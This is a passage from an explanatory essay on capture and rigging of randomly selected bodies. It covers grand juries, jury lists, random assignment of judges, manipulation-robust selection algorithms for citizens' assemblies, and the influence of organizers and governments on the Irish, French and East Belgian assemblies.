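Prosecutors can also influence jurors directly. In Chicago, a grand jury refused to indict six people who had protested outside an immigration building in the suburb of Broadview. A second presentation ended early, and the third produced an indictment in October 2025. Transcripts later showed that the prosecutor had personally vouched for the case and talked to jurors outside the room. A juror who called the case a "crock" had been sent away. The Justice Department dropped all the charges in May 2026 and began reviewing more than 1,000 other presentations,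 according to the Associated Press's *Sweeping review of grand jury presentations underway in Chicago following misconduct revelations* (2026). Chicago's US attorney told the judge that nobody had intended to mislead.

Prosecutors who remove a dissenter still need 12 votes to indict, but they silence someone who might persuade the other jurors. They could not have removed every opponent from a closely divided panel, because at least 16 jurors must be present.

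A grand jury's refusal may come too late to spare the accused from jail. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that prosecutors in Washington had charged people in the local court and kept them in jail while deciding whether to bring federal charges. Jones said an indictment alone would have forced the members of Congress to spend heavily on lawyers, whatever the verdict.

### The appointed officials in the same cases

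Career prosecutors were the first check on many of these cases, but they could only advise. According to Comey's lawyers in Associated Press' *Lawyers for ex-FBI Director James Comey will ask a judge to block* (2026), the prosecutor John Durham recommended in 2018 that nobody be charged over the 2016 leak, and a second investigation ended without charges in 2020. Later prosecutors filed the charge anyway. In Virginia, too, the administration could go ahead once it found one person willing to present the case, and Halligan presented Comey's case to the grand jury alone.

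US attorneys can refuse to seek an indictment, but the president can replace them. The Senate is supposed to approve the replacement, though the administration often made temporary appointments instead. Judges found that it had unlawfully appointed US attorneys in California, Nevada, New York, New Jersey and Virginia. In those places, the administration had bypassed the Senate's vote to put its own choice in charge of which cases went to grand juries.

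Judges were much harder to push aside. They have life tenure, except for magistrate judges, whom the district's judges appoint for fixed terms. By July 2026 judges had blocked, or prosecutors had withdrawn, at least 16 grand jury subpoenas. One judge found that two subpoenas to the Federal Reserve served mainly to pressure its chair, Jerome Powell, to lower interest rates or resign. Another judge, a Trump appointee, rejected a demand for the home addresses and phone numbers of thousands of people who had worked on the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia. Prosecutors issued these subpoenas in the name of grand jurors, but the jurors gave the targets no protection.

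Unlike the appointed officials, grand jurors had no post to lose or promotion to hope for. Federal secrecy also kept their names from the public, unlike those of the Fulton County grand jurors. Federal grand jurors could reject a case because it seemed unfair, without writing reasons that a higher court could overturn. A judge usually needs a legal ground, which may have little to do with whether the accusation is true. When the judge dismissed the first indictment of Letitia James, the ruling concerned only Halligan's appointment, so the department could go back to a grand jury ten days later. Grand jurors in Norfolk and Alexandria then refused to indict her.

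In the Broadview case, the first grand jury's refusal to indict did not end the prosecution, and the secrecy that protected the jurors also hid how the prosecutor had treated them. The public learned about the dismissed juror only because Judge April Perry, who said she had read hundreds if not thousands of grand jury transcripts, ordered the government to produce the complete transcripts in this case.

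## Rigging the pool or the draw, from hand-picked jury lists to assembly software

The grand jurors who refused to indict in 2025 and 2026 came from lists that federal courts compile mainly from voter rolls. Before 1968, officials at many of those courts instead wrote to trusted "key men", usually prominent residents such as employers, bankers and club officers, and asked them to suggest suitable jurors. A court could then draw fairly from the list, but the list held only people whom a key man knew and approved of.

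Defenders of the system said it produced responsible, literate jurors, and the Supreme Court never held it unconstitutional in itself. Its weakness was that people mostly know others like themselves. In 1966 a federal appeals court rejected a Georgia court's jury list because the officials and their contacts had put forward few Black residents.

### The numbers in Hidalgo County

Texas chose its grand juries by the key-man method, which involved no draw. A judge appointed three to five commissioners, who listed 15 to 20 names, and the judge then seated 12 who met the legal qualifications. Rodrigo Partida, convicted in Hidalgo County on the Mexican border, argued that this method had kept Mexican Americans off the grand jury that indicted him. His case reached the Supreme Court as *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977).

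Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 39% of the people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years (339 of 870). If *n* people are chosen at random from a population in which a share *p* belongs to a group, the expected number from the group is *np*. The standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that number, is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). Here the expected number is 688 and the standard deviation is about 12, so the actual number was about 29 standard deviations below the expected one. The Court put the probability of such a shortfall arising by chance, if ancestry had played no part, at less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

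Chief Justice Burger objected in dissent that the census figure included people who could not lawfully serve, such as noncitizens and those unable to read. The majority answered that Mexican Americans were still 65% of the county's residents over 25 who had some schooling. By the same formula, the number actually picked was about 16 standard deviations below what that share would predict. Texas never called the commissioners to explain how they had picked the names, and Partida won by five votes to four.

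The dissenters also pointed out that Mexican Americans held most of the elected offices in the county, and that the judge in Partida's case and three of the five commissioners were Mexican American. The Court's majority refused to assume that members of a group never discriminate against others in it. This also matters for capture, because a commissioner from a poor majority can still fill a list with his well-connected friends.

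Partida could prove his case because he could compare the surnames on the list with census figures. If the commissioners had chosen only friends of the sheriff, with the right mix of surnames, the same comparison would not have revealed it. Statistics can expose a packed list only when people were chosen by a trait that somebody has counted in the whole population.

### The reform of 1968 and its limits

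The Jury Selection and Service Act of 1968 ended the key-man system in federal courts. Each court had to adopt a written plan, take names at random from voter lists, and add other sources where those lists left out too much of the community. The act also replaced officials' opinions about who would make a good juror with fixed criteria such as age, citizenship and the ability to read English. Clerks originally had to draw the names in public, but Congress later required courts to post an explanation of the process instead.

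The states could keep their own methods, and Texas went on using commissioners for grand juries until 2015.

A random draw from an official list can still miss people. In 1992 a federal judge found that the jury list for the Hartford area of Connecticut contained nobody from Hartford itself, because a computer had read the "d" at the end of the city's name as a code for "deceased". The list also omitted nearby New Britain, and about two thirds of the area's Black and Hispanic adults lived in those two cities. The omissions were unplanned and continued for years before a defendant's challenge exposed them. Someone could have produced the same result deliberately by changing only a line or two of the program.

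### Drawing a judge for each case

Courts with appointed judges can also assign cases by lot. This is a hybrid, since politicians or judicial councils choose the pool and a draw picks from it. Random assignment limits what a faction gains from getting some of its people appointed. If a faction controls three of a court's 30 judges, it gets one of its own in 10% of the cases heard by a single judge and a majority in about 2% of those heard by three. A court president who assigns cases by hand could give the faction every case it cares about, so controlling the president is worth more to it than controlling several ordinary judges.

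The size of the pool also matters. In the federal court division in Amarillo, Texas, one judge has received nearly all new civil cases, so a plaintiff who files there can predict who will decide the case. In 2024 the Judicial Conference of the United States, which sets policy for federal courts, recommended drawing judges from the whole district for lawsuits that seek to block a policy statewide or nationwide. The northern Texas court declined to change its practice.

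In Portugal, prosecutors say that judges rigged the assignment of cases. Their case, Operação Lex, has 16 defendants, including Luís Vaz das Neves, a former president of Lisbon's Court of Appeal, and two former judges of that court, Rui Rangel and Fátima Galante. Prosecutors accuse Rangel of 21 crimes and describe a network of judges, lawyers and former football executives that tampered with the distribution of cases, according to Observador's *Operação Lex. Julgamento de Rui Rangel, Vaz das Neves* (2025). The judges' governing council expelled Rangel from the profession and forced Galante to retire.

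Suspicion that case allocation was rigged grew partly from one lawsuit. A lower court cleared the newspaper *Correio da Manhã* of wronging Rangel, the Court of Appeal ruled against the paper, and the Supreme Court cleared it again and ordered Rangel to pay damages. Portugal Resident's *Judicial uproar as investigation suggests system of allocating cases is rigged* describes a press investigation which suggested that certain cases had gone to certain judges so that they could decide them in a particular way.

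The criminal charges remain unproven. Vaz das Neves's lawyer has said that acquittal is the only possible outcome, and the lawyer for a businessman among the defendants called the accusation a theory without facts, as Observador's *Operação Lex. Primeira sessão termina inesperadamente 10 minutos depois de ter recomeçado* reported from the opening day in October 2025. The trial was still running in April 2026, according to Renascença's *Operação Lex. Advogado acusa juiz de agir ilegalmente ao impedir protesto* (2026). The Supreme Court used an electronic draw to choose the three judges hearing the case.

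A litigant sees only the name of the judge who gets the case, so one steered case looks like any other. Steering is easier to spot across several cases. If a court with 30 judges assigns cases at random, the chance that the same judge receives at least four of a businessman's five cases is about one in 5,500. Outsiders can notice such a pattern only if the court publishes its assignments and someone checks them.

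### Invitations first, then a draw among volunteers

Courts can order people to serve on a jury, but the organizers of a citizens' assembly have to ask. They usually start by inviting a random sample of households or residents, often thousands of them. The people who accept make up the pool, and they fill in a form with details such as their age, region and education level. Software then draws the panel from this pool under quotas, which set how many members must come from each group.

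The quotas are necessary because volunteers differ from the public. They often include too few people with little formal education or little interest in the topic. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the example of a 100-member climate assembly in a country where 18% of people are "not very concerned" about climate change. If only 5% of the volunteers feel that way, a simple lottery among them will select about five such members, but a fair reflection of the public needs 16 to 20.

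Random invitations give some protection against packing, because a faction can't simply send its supporters along. Suppose a city of 500,000 households sends out 10,000 invitations and 1,000 people accept. A faction with 500 households can expect about ten invitations. If all ten accept, the faction has 1% of the pool with only 0.1% of the city's households, a tenfold gain that comes entirely from its members' eagerness to take part. It can increase its share further if its members lie on the form.

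### What a lie on the form is worth

A panel of 20 might be drawn from 100 volunteers, 90 from a common group and ten from a scarce one, with quotas giving each group ten seats. An honest member of the common group has a 10 in 90 chance of selection, or 11%. If he claims to belong to the scarce group, he becomes one of 11 people competing for its ten seats, and his chance rises to 91%.

A larger pool reduces the gain from lying. With 900 volunteers from the common group and 100 from the scarce one, an honest member of the common group has a 1.1% chance of being picked and a liar has a 9.9% chance. Lying still makes him about nine times as likely to be picked, but it adds less than nine percentage points instead of 80.

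The larger pool helps more against a group of liars. If ten members of the common group lie in the small pool, 20 people compete for the scarce group's ten seats, and the liars can expect to take five. Each honest member of the scarce group, who was certain of a seat before, now has an even chance. If organizers can afford ten times as many invitations, ten liars can expect to take only about one seat, and a group would need 100 liars to take five.

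*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) bases a similar example on a real selection. Of 100 volunteers for a ten-person panel on climate policy, only four were less concerned about the climate, compared with one in five people in the population. Two seats were reserved for the less concerned, so a concerned volunteer had an 8% chance of being selected if he told the truth and a 40% chance if he lied. Organizers can check an address or a date of birth, but not an opinion. The lie would also be easy to think of, since anyone could guess that people who don't care about the climate rarely volunteer to discuss it.

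The researchers measure how much a liar can raise his own chance of selection or an ally's, lower somebody else's, or take seats away from another group. They also prove that no method can entirely remove the temptation to lie, because quotas that correct a lopsided pool must give some volunteers better odds than others.

### Four rules for the draw

In the examples so far, the quotas alone fix everyone's odds, so the choice of software makes no difference. The choice matters when quotas overlap, as they nearly always do, and many panels would satisfy them. The software must then follow one of several rules for how often to pick each possible panel.

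Leximin, which organizers use widely, makes the lowest chance that any volunteer has as high as possible, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. Minimax makes the highest chance as low as possible. Goldilocks, from Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, tries to limit both extremes. If *n* volunteers compete for *k* seats, the average chance is *k*/*n*, and Goldilocks picks the odds that make this score as small as possible:

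Goldilocks = (highest chance) ÷ (*k*/*n*) + γ × (*k*/*n*) ÷ (lowest chance)

The number γ sets the weight given to the lowest chance, and Baharav and Flanigan mostly use γ = 1. With that value, the score would be at its minimum of 2 if everybody had the same chance.

The fourth rule, maximum entropy, makes the draw as random as the quotas allow, so every panel that satisfies them is equally likely. De Azevedo and Gölz describe it as a simple procedure: draw the right number of volunteers at random, check the quotas, and start again if the panel breaks one. Because this would take far too long in practice, their program goes through the volunteers one at a time. For each person, it counts the valid panels still possible given the choices so far, and adds the person with probability equal to the share of those panels that include them. If there are too many quotas to count this way, it counts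 with some of them and checks the rest by trial and error. The program produced a panel within a 20-minute limit in 78 of 86 real selections. All eight failures involved at least eight categories of quota.

A made-up example, adapted from one by Flanigan and colleagues, shows how far the rules can differ. An assembly of 20 must have ten graduates and ten nongraduates, and also ten people worried about climate change and ten who are not. Of 1,000 volunteers, 500 are worried graduates, 250 are unworried graduates and 250 are worried nongraduates. The assembly would need an unworried nongraduate to balance each worried graduate, and no such person volunteered, so none of the 500 can be chosen.

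Now suppose one of the 500 claims to be an unworried nongraduate. Panels that include him have room for exactly one of the other 499. If the software puts him on a share *x* of its panels, his chance of selection is *x*, each of the other 499 has a chance of *x*/499, and everybody else has a chance of (10 − *x*)/250.

Leximin sets *x*, the liar's chance of selection, to 1, because that does the most for the 499 people with the lowest chance. Minimax lowers *x* until it equals everybody else's chance, at about 4%. Goldilocks minimizes *x*/0.02 + 0.02 × 499/*x*, which gives 45%. Maximum entropy gives every possible panel an equal chance, and since 86 panels include the liar for every 100 that don't, he is picked 46% of the time.

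| Rule | Liar's chance, 1,000 volunteers | Liar's chance, 10,000 volunteers | Chance of each honest worried graduate, 1,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Goldilocks | 45% | 14% | 0.09% |
| Maximum entropy | 46% | 7.5% | 0.09% |
| Minimax | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.008% |

So the lie always succeeds under Leximin, however many people volunteer. Minimax almost removes the reward for lying, but only by leaving nearly everyone in the largest group with no real chance of being picked. An organizer who noticed that half of the volunteers could never be picked would probably loosen the quotas, so real cases should be less extreme.

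### What each rule guarantees

Leximin offers no general protection against lying. Flanigan and colleagues prove that there are pools of any size in which one liar can go from no chance of selection to certain selection. In some pools, a group of liars smaller than half the panel can each take a seat for their own side every time. In tests on eight real pools, the gain from lying under Leximin stayed high even when the pool was large.

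Under Minimax, the most a liar can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of volunteers, *n*, grows, and no rule can do better. But Minimax often gives many volunteers no chance of being selected, which would let them argue that the lottery was never open to them.

Goldilocks guarantees that if *c* people lie together, none of them can raise his chance by more than a constant times √*c*/*n*. It also keeps the lowest chance above a constant divided by (√*c* × *n*). These guarantees require that every volunteer could sit on some valid panel before anyone lied, and that no type of volunteer is rare. The example breaks the first condition, which is why Goldilocks does worse there than these bounds. On real data, Baharav and Flanigan found that it came close to the best possible result for both the highest and lowest chances.

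De Azevedo and Gölz prove that maximum entropy protects against all three kinds of damage as well as any rule can, under assumptions like those that Flanigan and colleagues used for Minimax. However, it gives the unluckiest volunteers a smaller chance of being selected. In the 47 real selections where they could compare the methods, the lowest chance in a typical case was about 0.8% under maximum entropy and 5% under Leximin or Goldilocks.

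The highest chance of selection in a typical case was 100%, or very close to it, under all three rules. In at least half of these assemblies, then, someone had such a rare combination of traits that the quotas practically required choosing that person. This limits what any software can do. A faction that can guess which combination will be scarce, and can find or invent one person who has it, is nearly certain to get a seat.

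The proofs assume a liar who knows the whole pool, which real volunteers don't. But some patterns repeat from one assembly to the next, such as the shortage of people with little education, so a rough guess may be enough to gain from lying. These studies calculate what a liar could gain, but not how many volunteers lie.

One member who lied to get into an assembly of 20 or 100 people rarely decides anything. A faction needs many liars to change a vote, and each must pass any checks the organizers make and keep the plan secret. Lying is therefore a slow way to capture an assembly, though a single well-prepared member might still influence what the others hear.

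### Letting outsiders check the draw

Participants and the public can't see what the software does, so they can easily suspect the people who run it. Organizers can address this by doing the last step in public. The software produces a list of, say, 1,000 panels that all satisfy the quotas, some of which may be repeated, and the organizers publish it with numbers in place of names. They then draw three balls marked 0 to 9 in front of an audience, and the three digits pick the panel.

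A volunteer who knows his own number can count the published panels that include him. If he is on 150 of 1,000, his chance of selection was 15%. Anyone can check that each panel meets the quotas and that no group of volunteers appears suspiciously often. An organizer who wanted to get a friend selected would have to put that friend on most of the panels.

The method suits Leximin better than maximum entropy. Leximin chooses among relatively few panels, so a list of 1,000 can reproduce everyone's odds almost exactly. Maximum entropy chooses among an enormous number, so organizers can only publish a random sample of them. With 1,000 volunteers and a list of 10,000 panels, de Azevedo and Gölz calculate with 99% confidence that nobody's chance will be off by more than 2.5 percentage points. An error that size would be large, since the average chance may be only a few percent.

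Many different lists give every volunteer the same odds, so under either rule an organizer could have the software produce several and publish the one with the most agreeable combinations of people. Maximum entropy limits this because the quotas alone determine how likely each panel should be. But outsiders would still have to trust that the published sample was the only one drawn. They could confirm it by rerunning the software on the anonymized data, from a starting number fixed publicly beforehand.

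### What organizers can rig

Volunteers can lie only about themselves, but organizers decide whom to invite, which traits get quotas, how many seats each group receives and whose answers to check. People cannot check these decisions by watching the public draw, just as Florentines could watch a notary draw slips without learning who had filled the bag.

Leaving out a quota may be the simplest way to rig a panel and the hardest to call cheating. In the real climate case, 96 of 100 volunteers belonged to the more concerned group, compared with 80% of the public. If the organizers had balanced their ten members by age and sex but not by opinion, and otherwise drawn them by plain lottery, about 65% of panels would have included no one from the less concerned group. Every step would have been random, and the organizers could have defended the omission by saying that asking about opinions was intrusive.

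A wide quota also leaves room for bias. *Mini-Public Selection* points out that if an organizer requires 16 to 20 unconcerned members out of 100, software can meet the rule by choosing only panels with exactly 16, though the organizer may expect an average of 18. The paper suggests requiring the right average across all possible panels, in addition to the quota for each one. If the list of panels were published, anyone could detect such a bias by counting the unconcerned members.

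Organizers can protect themselves from accusations of rigging by fixing the quotas before they see the pool and taking the target figures from a census or a survey that somebody else conducted. Somebody must still decide which traits get quotas. A government that commissions an assembly on its own powers, for example, has an interest in whether there is a quota for how people voted.

Recruiters can also skip the procedure. Between 2017 and 2018, an employee involved in recruiting for the Irish Citizens' Assembly found seven members among his personal contacts. Nothing suggests that he wanted a particular result, but opponents of the assembly's recommendations used the breach to question whether the whole body was biased. Someone who wanted to discredit an assembly might therefore do better by exposing a small irregularity than by trying to win its vote.

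### After the draw

A panel that matches the public when it is drawn may not match it by the first meeting, because months can pass in between and some members drop out, often at the last moment. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, studied 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with insecure housing and those with the least education dropped out at the highest rates.

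Organizers usually keep alternates ready, so whoever picks the alternates has some influence over who sits on the panel. Some organizers draw a complete second panel the same way as the first. Others use their own judgment to invite extra people from the groups they expect to drop out. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate who will drop out, and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. Their method needs fewer alternates and keeps panels more representative of the public.

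The method also removes the lottery from this stage. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth observe in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) that if one set of people scores best, the method always chooses that set, so some volunteers are certain to be picked. Anyone who knew the pool and the estimates could work out the names in advance, which a draw is supposed to prevent. A faction that could persuade or frighten a few members into leaving would know who was likely to replace them.

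Gambhir and colleagues instead choose a panel that should survive dropouts without alternates, and let the organizer set a floor and a ceiling on every volunteer's chance of selection. With a ceiling of 20%, for instance, nobody could count on a seat. Tightening these limits makes the panel less representative, roughly in proportion.

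## Citizens' assemblies: who sets the question and who has the last word

Even a panel chosen by a fair draw depends on whoever decides what it will discuss and what happens to its answer. Officials can usually ignore a citizens' assembly's recommendation, whereas prosecutors have to find a way around a grand jury's refusal to indict. Evidence from nearly 200 assemblies and similar panels suggests that most have had little effect because politicians adopted only the proposals they liked, according to *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022). The paper names Ireland as an important exception.

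The table sets out who controlled three well-known assemblies.

| | Ireland, on abortion (2016–17) | France, on climate (2019–20) | East Belgium (since 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who convened it | Parliament | The president | Parliament, under a permanent law |
| Who chose the question | Parliament | The prime minister | A council of former members, with some input from parliament |
| Who picked the experts | The chair, a judge, with an expert group | A committee whose two heads the prime minister named | Accounts differ |
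| Who ran the sessions | The chair | Hired facilitators | A moderator chosen by a parliamentary employee |
| Who could set the result aside | Government and parliament, then the voters | President, government and parliament | Parliament and government |

### Ireland, where the voters decided

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so voters had sign-off power over every amendment before the first assembly met. In 2012 parliament set up a convention of 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, and gave it a list of topics that included same-sex marriage. The convention recommended allowing it, and 62% of voters agreed in May 2015. On the same day, 73% rejected another of its recommendations, a lower minimum age for presidential candidates.

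The assembly that followed had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. No politicians sat in it, but parliament set its questions. The first was about the constitutional clause that banned almost all abortions. Members recommended changing it, a parliamentary committee reviewed their recommendations, and in May 2018 66% of voters agreed to replace the clause. Voters had now voted as the citizens advised in two of the three referendums.

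The government still decided which recommendations reached the voters. The convention had also recommended lowering the voting age, but the referendum that ministers promised never took place. A later assembly proposed new wording for the constitution's passages on the family and on women's duties in the home. The government wrote its own two amendments instead, with a weaker commitment to support carers, and voters rejected both by large margins in March 2024.

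A faction in government could therefore shelve or rewrite an Irish assembly's proposal without influencing any of its members. A faction that had captured the assembly would have gained only a recommendation, which still needed the electorate's approval. But Giraudet and colleagues cite studies from the United States, Canada and Ireland which found that such panels can increase public support for a proposal, so a captured assembly could mislead voters who trusted it.

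### France and the promise of "no filter"

The French convention grew out of the Yellow Vest protests, which began in November 2018 partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. In April 2019 President Emmanuel Macron announced that 150 randomly selected citizens would propose climate measures. The prime minister asked them in a letter for ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the ministries. In return he wanted texts ready to become law, so the convention had six legal experts to draft them.

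The members met for nine months and in June 2020 approved 149 proposals. The campaign group Democracy International described the outcome as binding, but no law required President Macron to keep his promise, and he could not commit parliament to anything. A week after the last session he accepted 146 proposals and rejected three, which would have rewritten the constitution's preamble, taxed corporate dividends at 4% and lowered the motorway speed limit. The government turned many of the others into a bill. Members of the National Assembly proposed more than 7,000 amendments to it before a law passed in July 2021. Macron had also accepted a referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution's first article, but he could not get the parliamentary support to hold it.

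Counts of how many of the proposals France adopted differ. Carbone 4, a climate consultancy, found that 18 had become law as written, 105 had become law in part and 26 had been left out. The government claimed that it had left only three entirely undone, while an article in *Revue Politique et Parlementaire* put the share adopted unchanged at 10%. The most recent count, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), found that France had implemented 20% of the recommendations and another 51% in modified form.

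Estimates of the share of proposals that survived intact range from 10% to 20%, and of the share that disappeared, from 2% to 29%. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the 2025 study looked at the longer term. But most of the disagreement concerns the large middle group, which includes both proposals that lost a detail and proposals that lost their main purpose. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, and the law set the limit at two and a half. Any study would count that proposal as "modified", but the law allows far more flights than the convention wanted.

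Averchenkova and colleagues conclude that the convention influenced policy more than people generally assume. They also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. The European Climate Foundation commissioned their study, and Laurence Tubiana, who has led that foundation, co-chaired the committee that ran the convention. This is a possible conflict of interest, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

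The members were less satisfied, and in February 2021 they graded the government's follow-up at 3.3 out of 10 on average. About 20 of the 96 ballots gave zero, apparently in protest, but without them the average would still have been only about 4.2. The government itself estimated that its bill would achieve between half and two thirds of the emissions target.

### How far the organizers steered the members

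About thirty social scientists watched the whole French convention, with access to its plenary sessions and small groups, so the evidence on organizers' influence is unusually detailed. The prime minister named Tubiana and Thierry Pech, the head of the think tank Terra Nova, to lead the governance committee, and they appointed 13 other people to it. Two seats rotated among the citizens.

The committee divided the members into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption and work. All five concerned the demand for energy, which left little room to discuss how France should produce it, including the role of nuclear power. The committee also chose most of the speakers, without consistently explaining why, and did not act on several of the members' requests. Speakers on the same topic usually took turns and could not challenge one another's evidence. Deliberative Democracy Digest's *The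 promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* adds that many speakers agreed with each other or kept their disagreements vague, which could give members the impression that there was no political choice to make.

The observers saw some experts push for measures or dismiss them, and one of the committee's two heads speak as an expert. Members learned the voting rules only hours before the final votes. They had to approve or reject proposals in 44 blocks, some with as many as 13 measures, so they couldn't reject one measure without losing the rest of its block. All but two blocks won at least 85% of the vote. Giraudet and colleagues think the block votes helped produce these high scores, although they also credit the trust that had grown between the groups.

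Yet the organizers did not get everything they wanted. The committee put the carbon tax on the agenda, and in the first session 72 of 136 members who answered a survey supported raising it. Then a few members angrily interrupted a session with economists, arguing that the convention wasn't there to make up for the government's failures, and the convention never took the subject up again. Prominent organizers encouraged the members to send their proposals to a referendum, but 60 to 80% voted against a referendum on the technical measures. The members also went beyond the prime minister's letter by proposing a crime of "ecocide", meaning severe destruction of the environment.

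Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organizers' influence was significant but left the members free to choose. Their survey partly supports this. Only seven of 63 members said the governance committee had proposed measures the citizens hadn't thought of, but 27 said so of the outside experts, most of whom the committee had picked. People may also not notice when organizers influence them by leaving a subject out. For example, nobody knows what the members would have proposed if a sixth group had spent nine months on nuclear power.

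The carbon tax episode shows that members could defy the organizers, but also that a handful of determined people could remove a subject that about half of the others had been willing to support. A faction with a few members inside an assembly might find it easier to remove a subject than to win a vote.

### Whom the lobbyists approached

*Who's after the French "Citizens' Climate Convention"?* (Verheecke and Petitjean, 2021) reports that business groups paid little attention to the convention while it was meeting. Once Macron had promised to pass the proposals on, the car, aviation, farm chemical and advertising industries lobbied hard to weaken them through trade associations, hired consultants and friendly officials. The civil aviation authority estimated in a study that a green tax on air fares would cost €3 billion and eliminate 70,000 jobs, and the industry quoted those figures widely.

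Verheecke and Petitjean, who write for a group that campaigns against corporate influence, treat lobbying as the reason the bill was weak. They relied on leaked letters, position papers and a public register with large gaps, which document the lobbying better than its effect. Covid had also hit several of these industries, which gave ministers a reason besides lobbying to go easy on them. For *The deliberative imperative, a reconfiguration of negotiations between power and interest groups*, the political scientist Baeckelandt observed the convention for about 200 hours and interviewed 20 representatives of interest groups and organizers. He reports the same sequence, in which business groups attacked the proposals when the convention ended and environmental groups later complained that lobbying had stripped them of substance.

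Lobbyists had opportunities to reach the members before the final vote on the proposals. Organizers encouraged the citizens to meet businesses, unions and politicians between sessions, and the committee closed the small groups to keep out external influence only from the sixth session. But the best-documented approach to the members themselves was mild and came in October 2020, four months after the vote, when the aircraft engine maker Safran invited some of them to visit a factory. By then they could no longer change the proposals, although they could still speak up for them in public.

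### A permanent council in East Belgium

The German-speaking region of Belgium, which has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, tried to stop politicians from setting the agenda for its citizens' assemblies. In February 2019 its parliament, which makes law on matters such as health and education, created a permanent council of 24 people drawn by lot from former assembly members. The council chooses the subjects for new assemblies and follows up their recommendations. In the original design, politicians had "no control over the topics", according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*.

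Parliament has since amended the law so that at least one topic must come from its Bureau, where the parties settle the parliamentary agenda (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025, *The Ostbelgien Model*). Members of parliament had a sensible reason: they wanted citizens' advice on matters they were about to decide. Velghe and colleagues, who have followed the project from its conception, still think that parliament's control over the agenda needs watching. The council gained too, as its representatives now meet ministers and sit in on committee meetings about the recommendations, which the original law did not provide for.

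It is harder to establish who controls the evidence. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) describes a permanent secretary, employed by parliament, who draws the council's members, invites the experts and selects the moderator. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* instead says that the assembly's own members word the question and choose the experts. Both accounts could be partly right. Under an early proposal, newDemocracy's *Eupen Model* (2019), the secretariat would make a list of experts, and if members choose from such a list, they control only part of the selection.

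The recommendations are not binding, but the responsible parliamentary committee has to discuss them with the assembly members in public and meet again within a year to report on progress. The first four assemblies produced 41 recommendations that parliament adopted in whole or in modified form, including scholarships for student nurses and relatives' councils in care homes. That number comes from the parliament's side, and Velghe and colleagues note that early recommendations often asked for things that already existed to some degree. The ban on smartphones in schools is a clearer case. One assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group argued for a total one, and it took effect in 2025.

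Paris has adapted the model by letting an assembly of 100 residents, drawn by lot, draft local laws. The city council passed the first, on homelessness, in July 2024. Drafting a law gives the citizens more influence than making a recommendation, but elected councillors still vote on it.

### Rules that protect an assembly

Terra Nova's *Citizen's Climate Convention* responds to critics of the French experiment by proposing a few principles with the force of law. These would require a clear commitment from the convener, independent organizers, information from more than one side, and a transparent process. Anybody could then hold a government or an organizer to those rules. Pech leads Terra Nova and ran the convention, so the response is partly a defense of his own work.

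The French evidence suggests that these rules would help, but that each depends on the people who apply it. A governance committee reduces a government's control over the agenda, but in France the prime minister chose the two people who picked most of the committee. Publishing the evidence lets outsiders see which experts spoke, and it would have shown that energy supply was not debated, though only to people who thought to check. East Belgium's approach goes further because a randomly selected council has less reason than a minister to avoid an awkward topic, but the parliament that gave the council this power could take part of it back by amending an ordinary law.

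Governments still use assemblies mostly for advice. *La légitimité des membres des assemblées citoyennes*, by Sissoko-Noblot, recounts how 185 randomly selected French citizens discussed the end of life at the government's request in 2023. About three quarters of them favored allowing some form of assisted dying, and the National Assembly first passed a bill to permit it in May 2025. *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from the British research center CAST, concludes that national climate assemblies have had limited influence on policy and that policymakers often decide their format and focus.

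### Why a clean record proves little

Nobody appears to have delivered a bag of cash for any of the 150 French members, as the plotters in Minneapolis did for a juror. Buying a majority of the convention would have meant approaching 76 people, any of whom might have gone to the police, for a recommendation the president could reject a week later. The firms got much of what they wanted by lawfully lobbying the ministries and parliament, which had the last word. An advisory assembly is seldom worth corrupting, so its members' good behavior is very weak evidence of how they would behave if their vote were final.

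The evidence on organizers' influence applies better to a binding assembly, because it would also need somebody to choose its speakers and write its ballot. If anything, a government would have more reason to steer a vote it could not overrule.

The French members would also have been much easier to reach than an Athenian jury. They served for nine months, the convention broadcast some of its sessions, and about a dozen members became well known even though the organizers withheld surnames by default. At least six later joined political parties and ran for office, so a faction could have offered some of them the kind of future reward that random selection is supposed to make useless. In the discussion *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023), Bagg warned that powerful interests would find a way to influence a small group of randomly chosen citizens with ultimate power. He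 thought they might even succeed more often than with politicians, because such citizens have no ties to larger social groups.

In two surveys of about 1,000 French people each in 2020, 68% and then 63% supported a permanent assembly of 150 citizens drawn by lot that could veto laws passed by parliament. Only 32% and 28%, respectively, were confident that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues.

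## Lottocracy and oversight juries: the argument that elections invite capture

The citizens' chamber that most French respondents liked would have shared power with elected politicians. The American philosopher Alexander Guerrero wants to replace elected politicians with bodies chosen by lot, which would make the laws. He defended this system, which he calls lottocracy, in a 2014 article, *Against Elections*, and at greater length in the book *Lottocracy* (2024). His is the most developed version of the argument that elections invite capture. Several critics accept much of his account of what is wrong with elections but reject lottocracy as the solution.

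### From busy voters to captured officials

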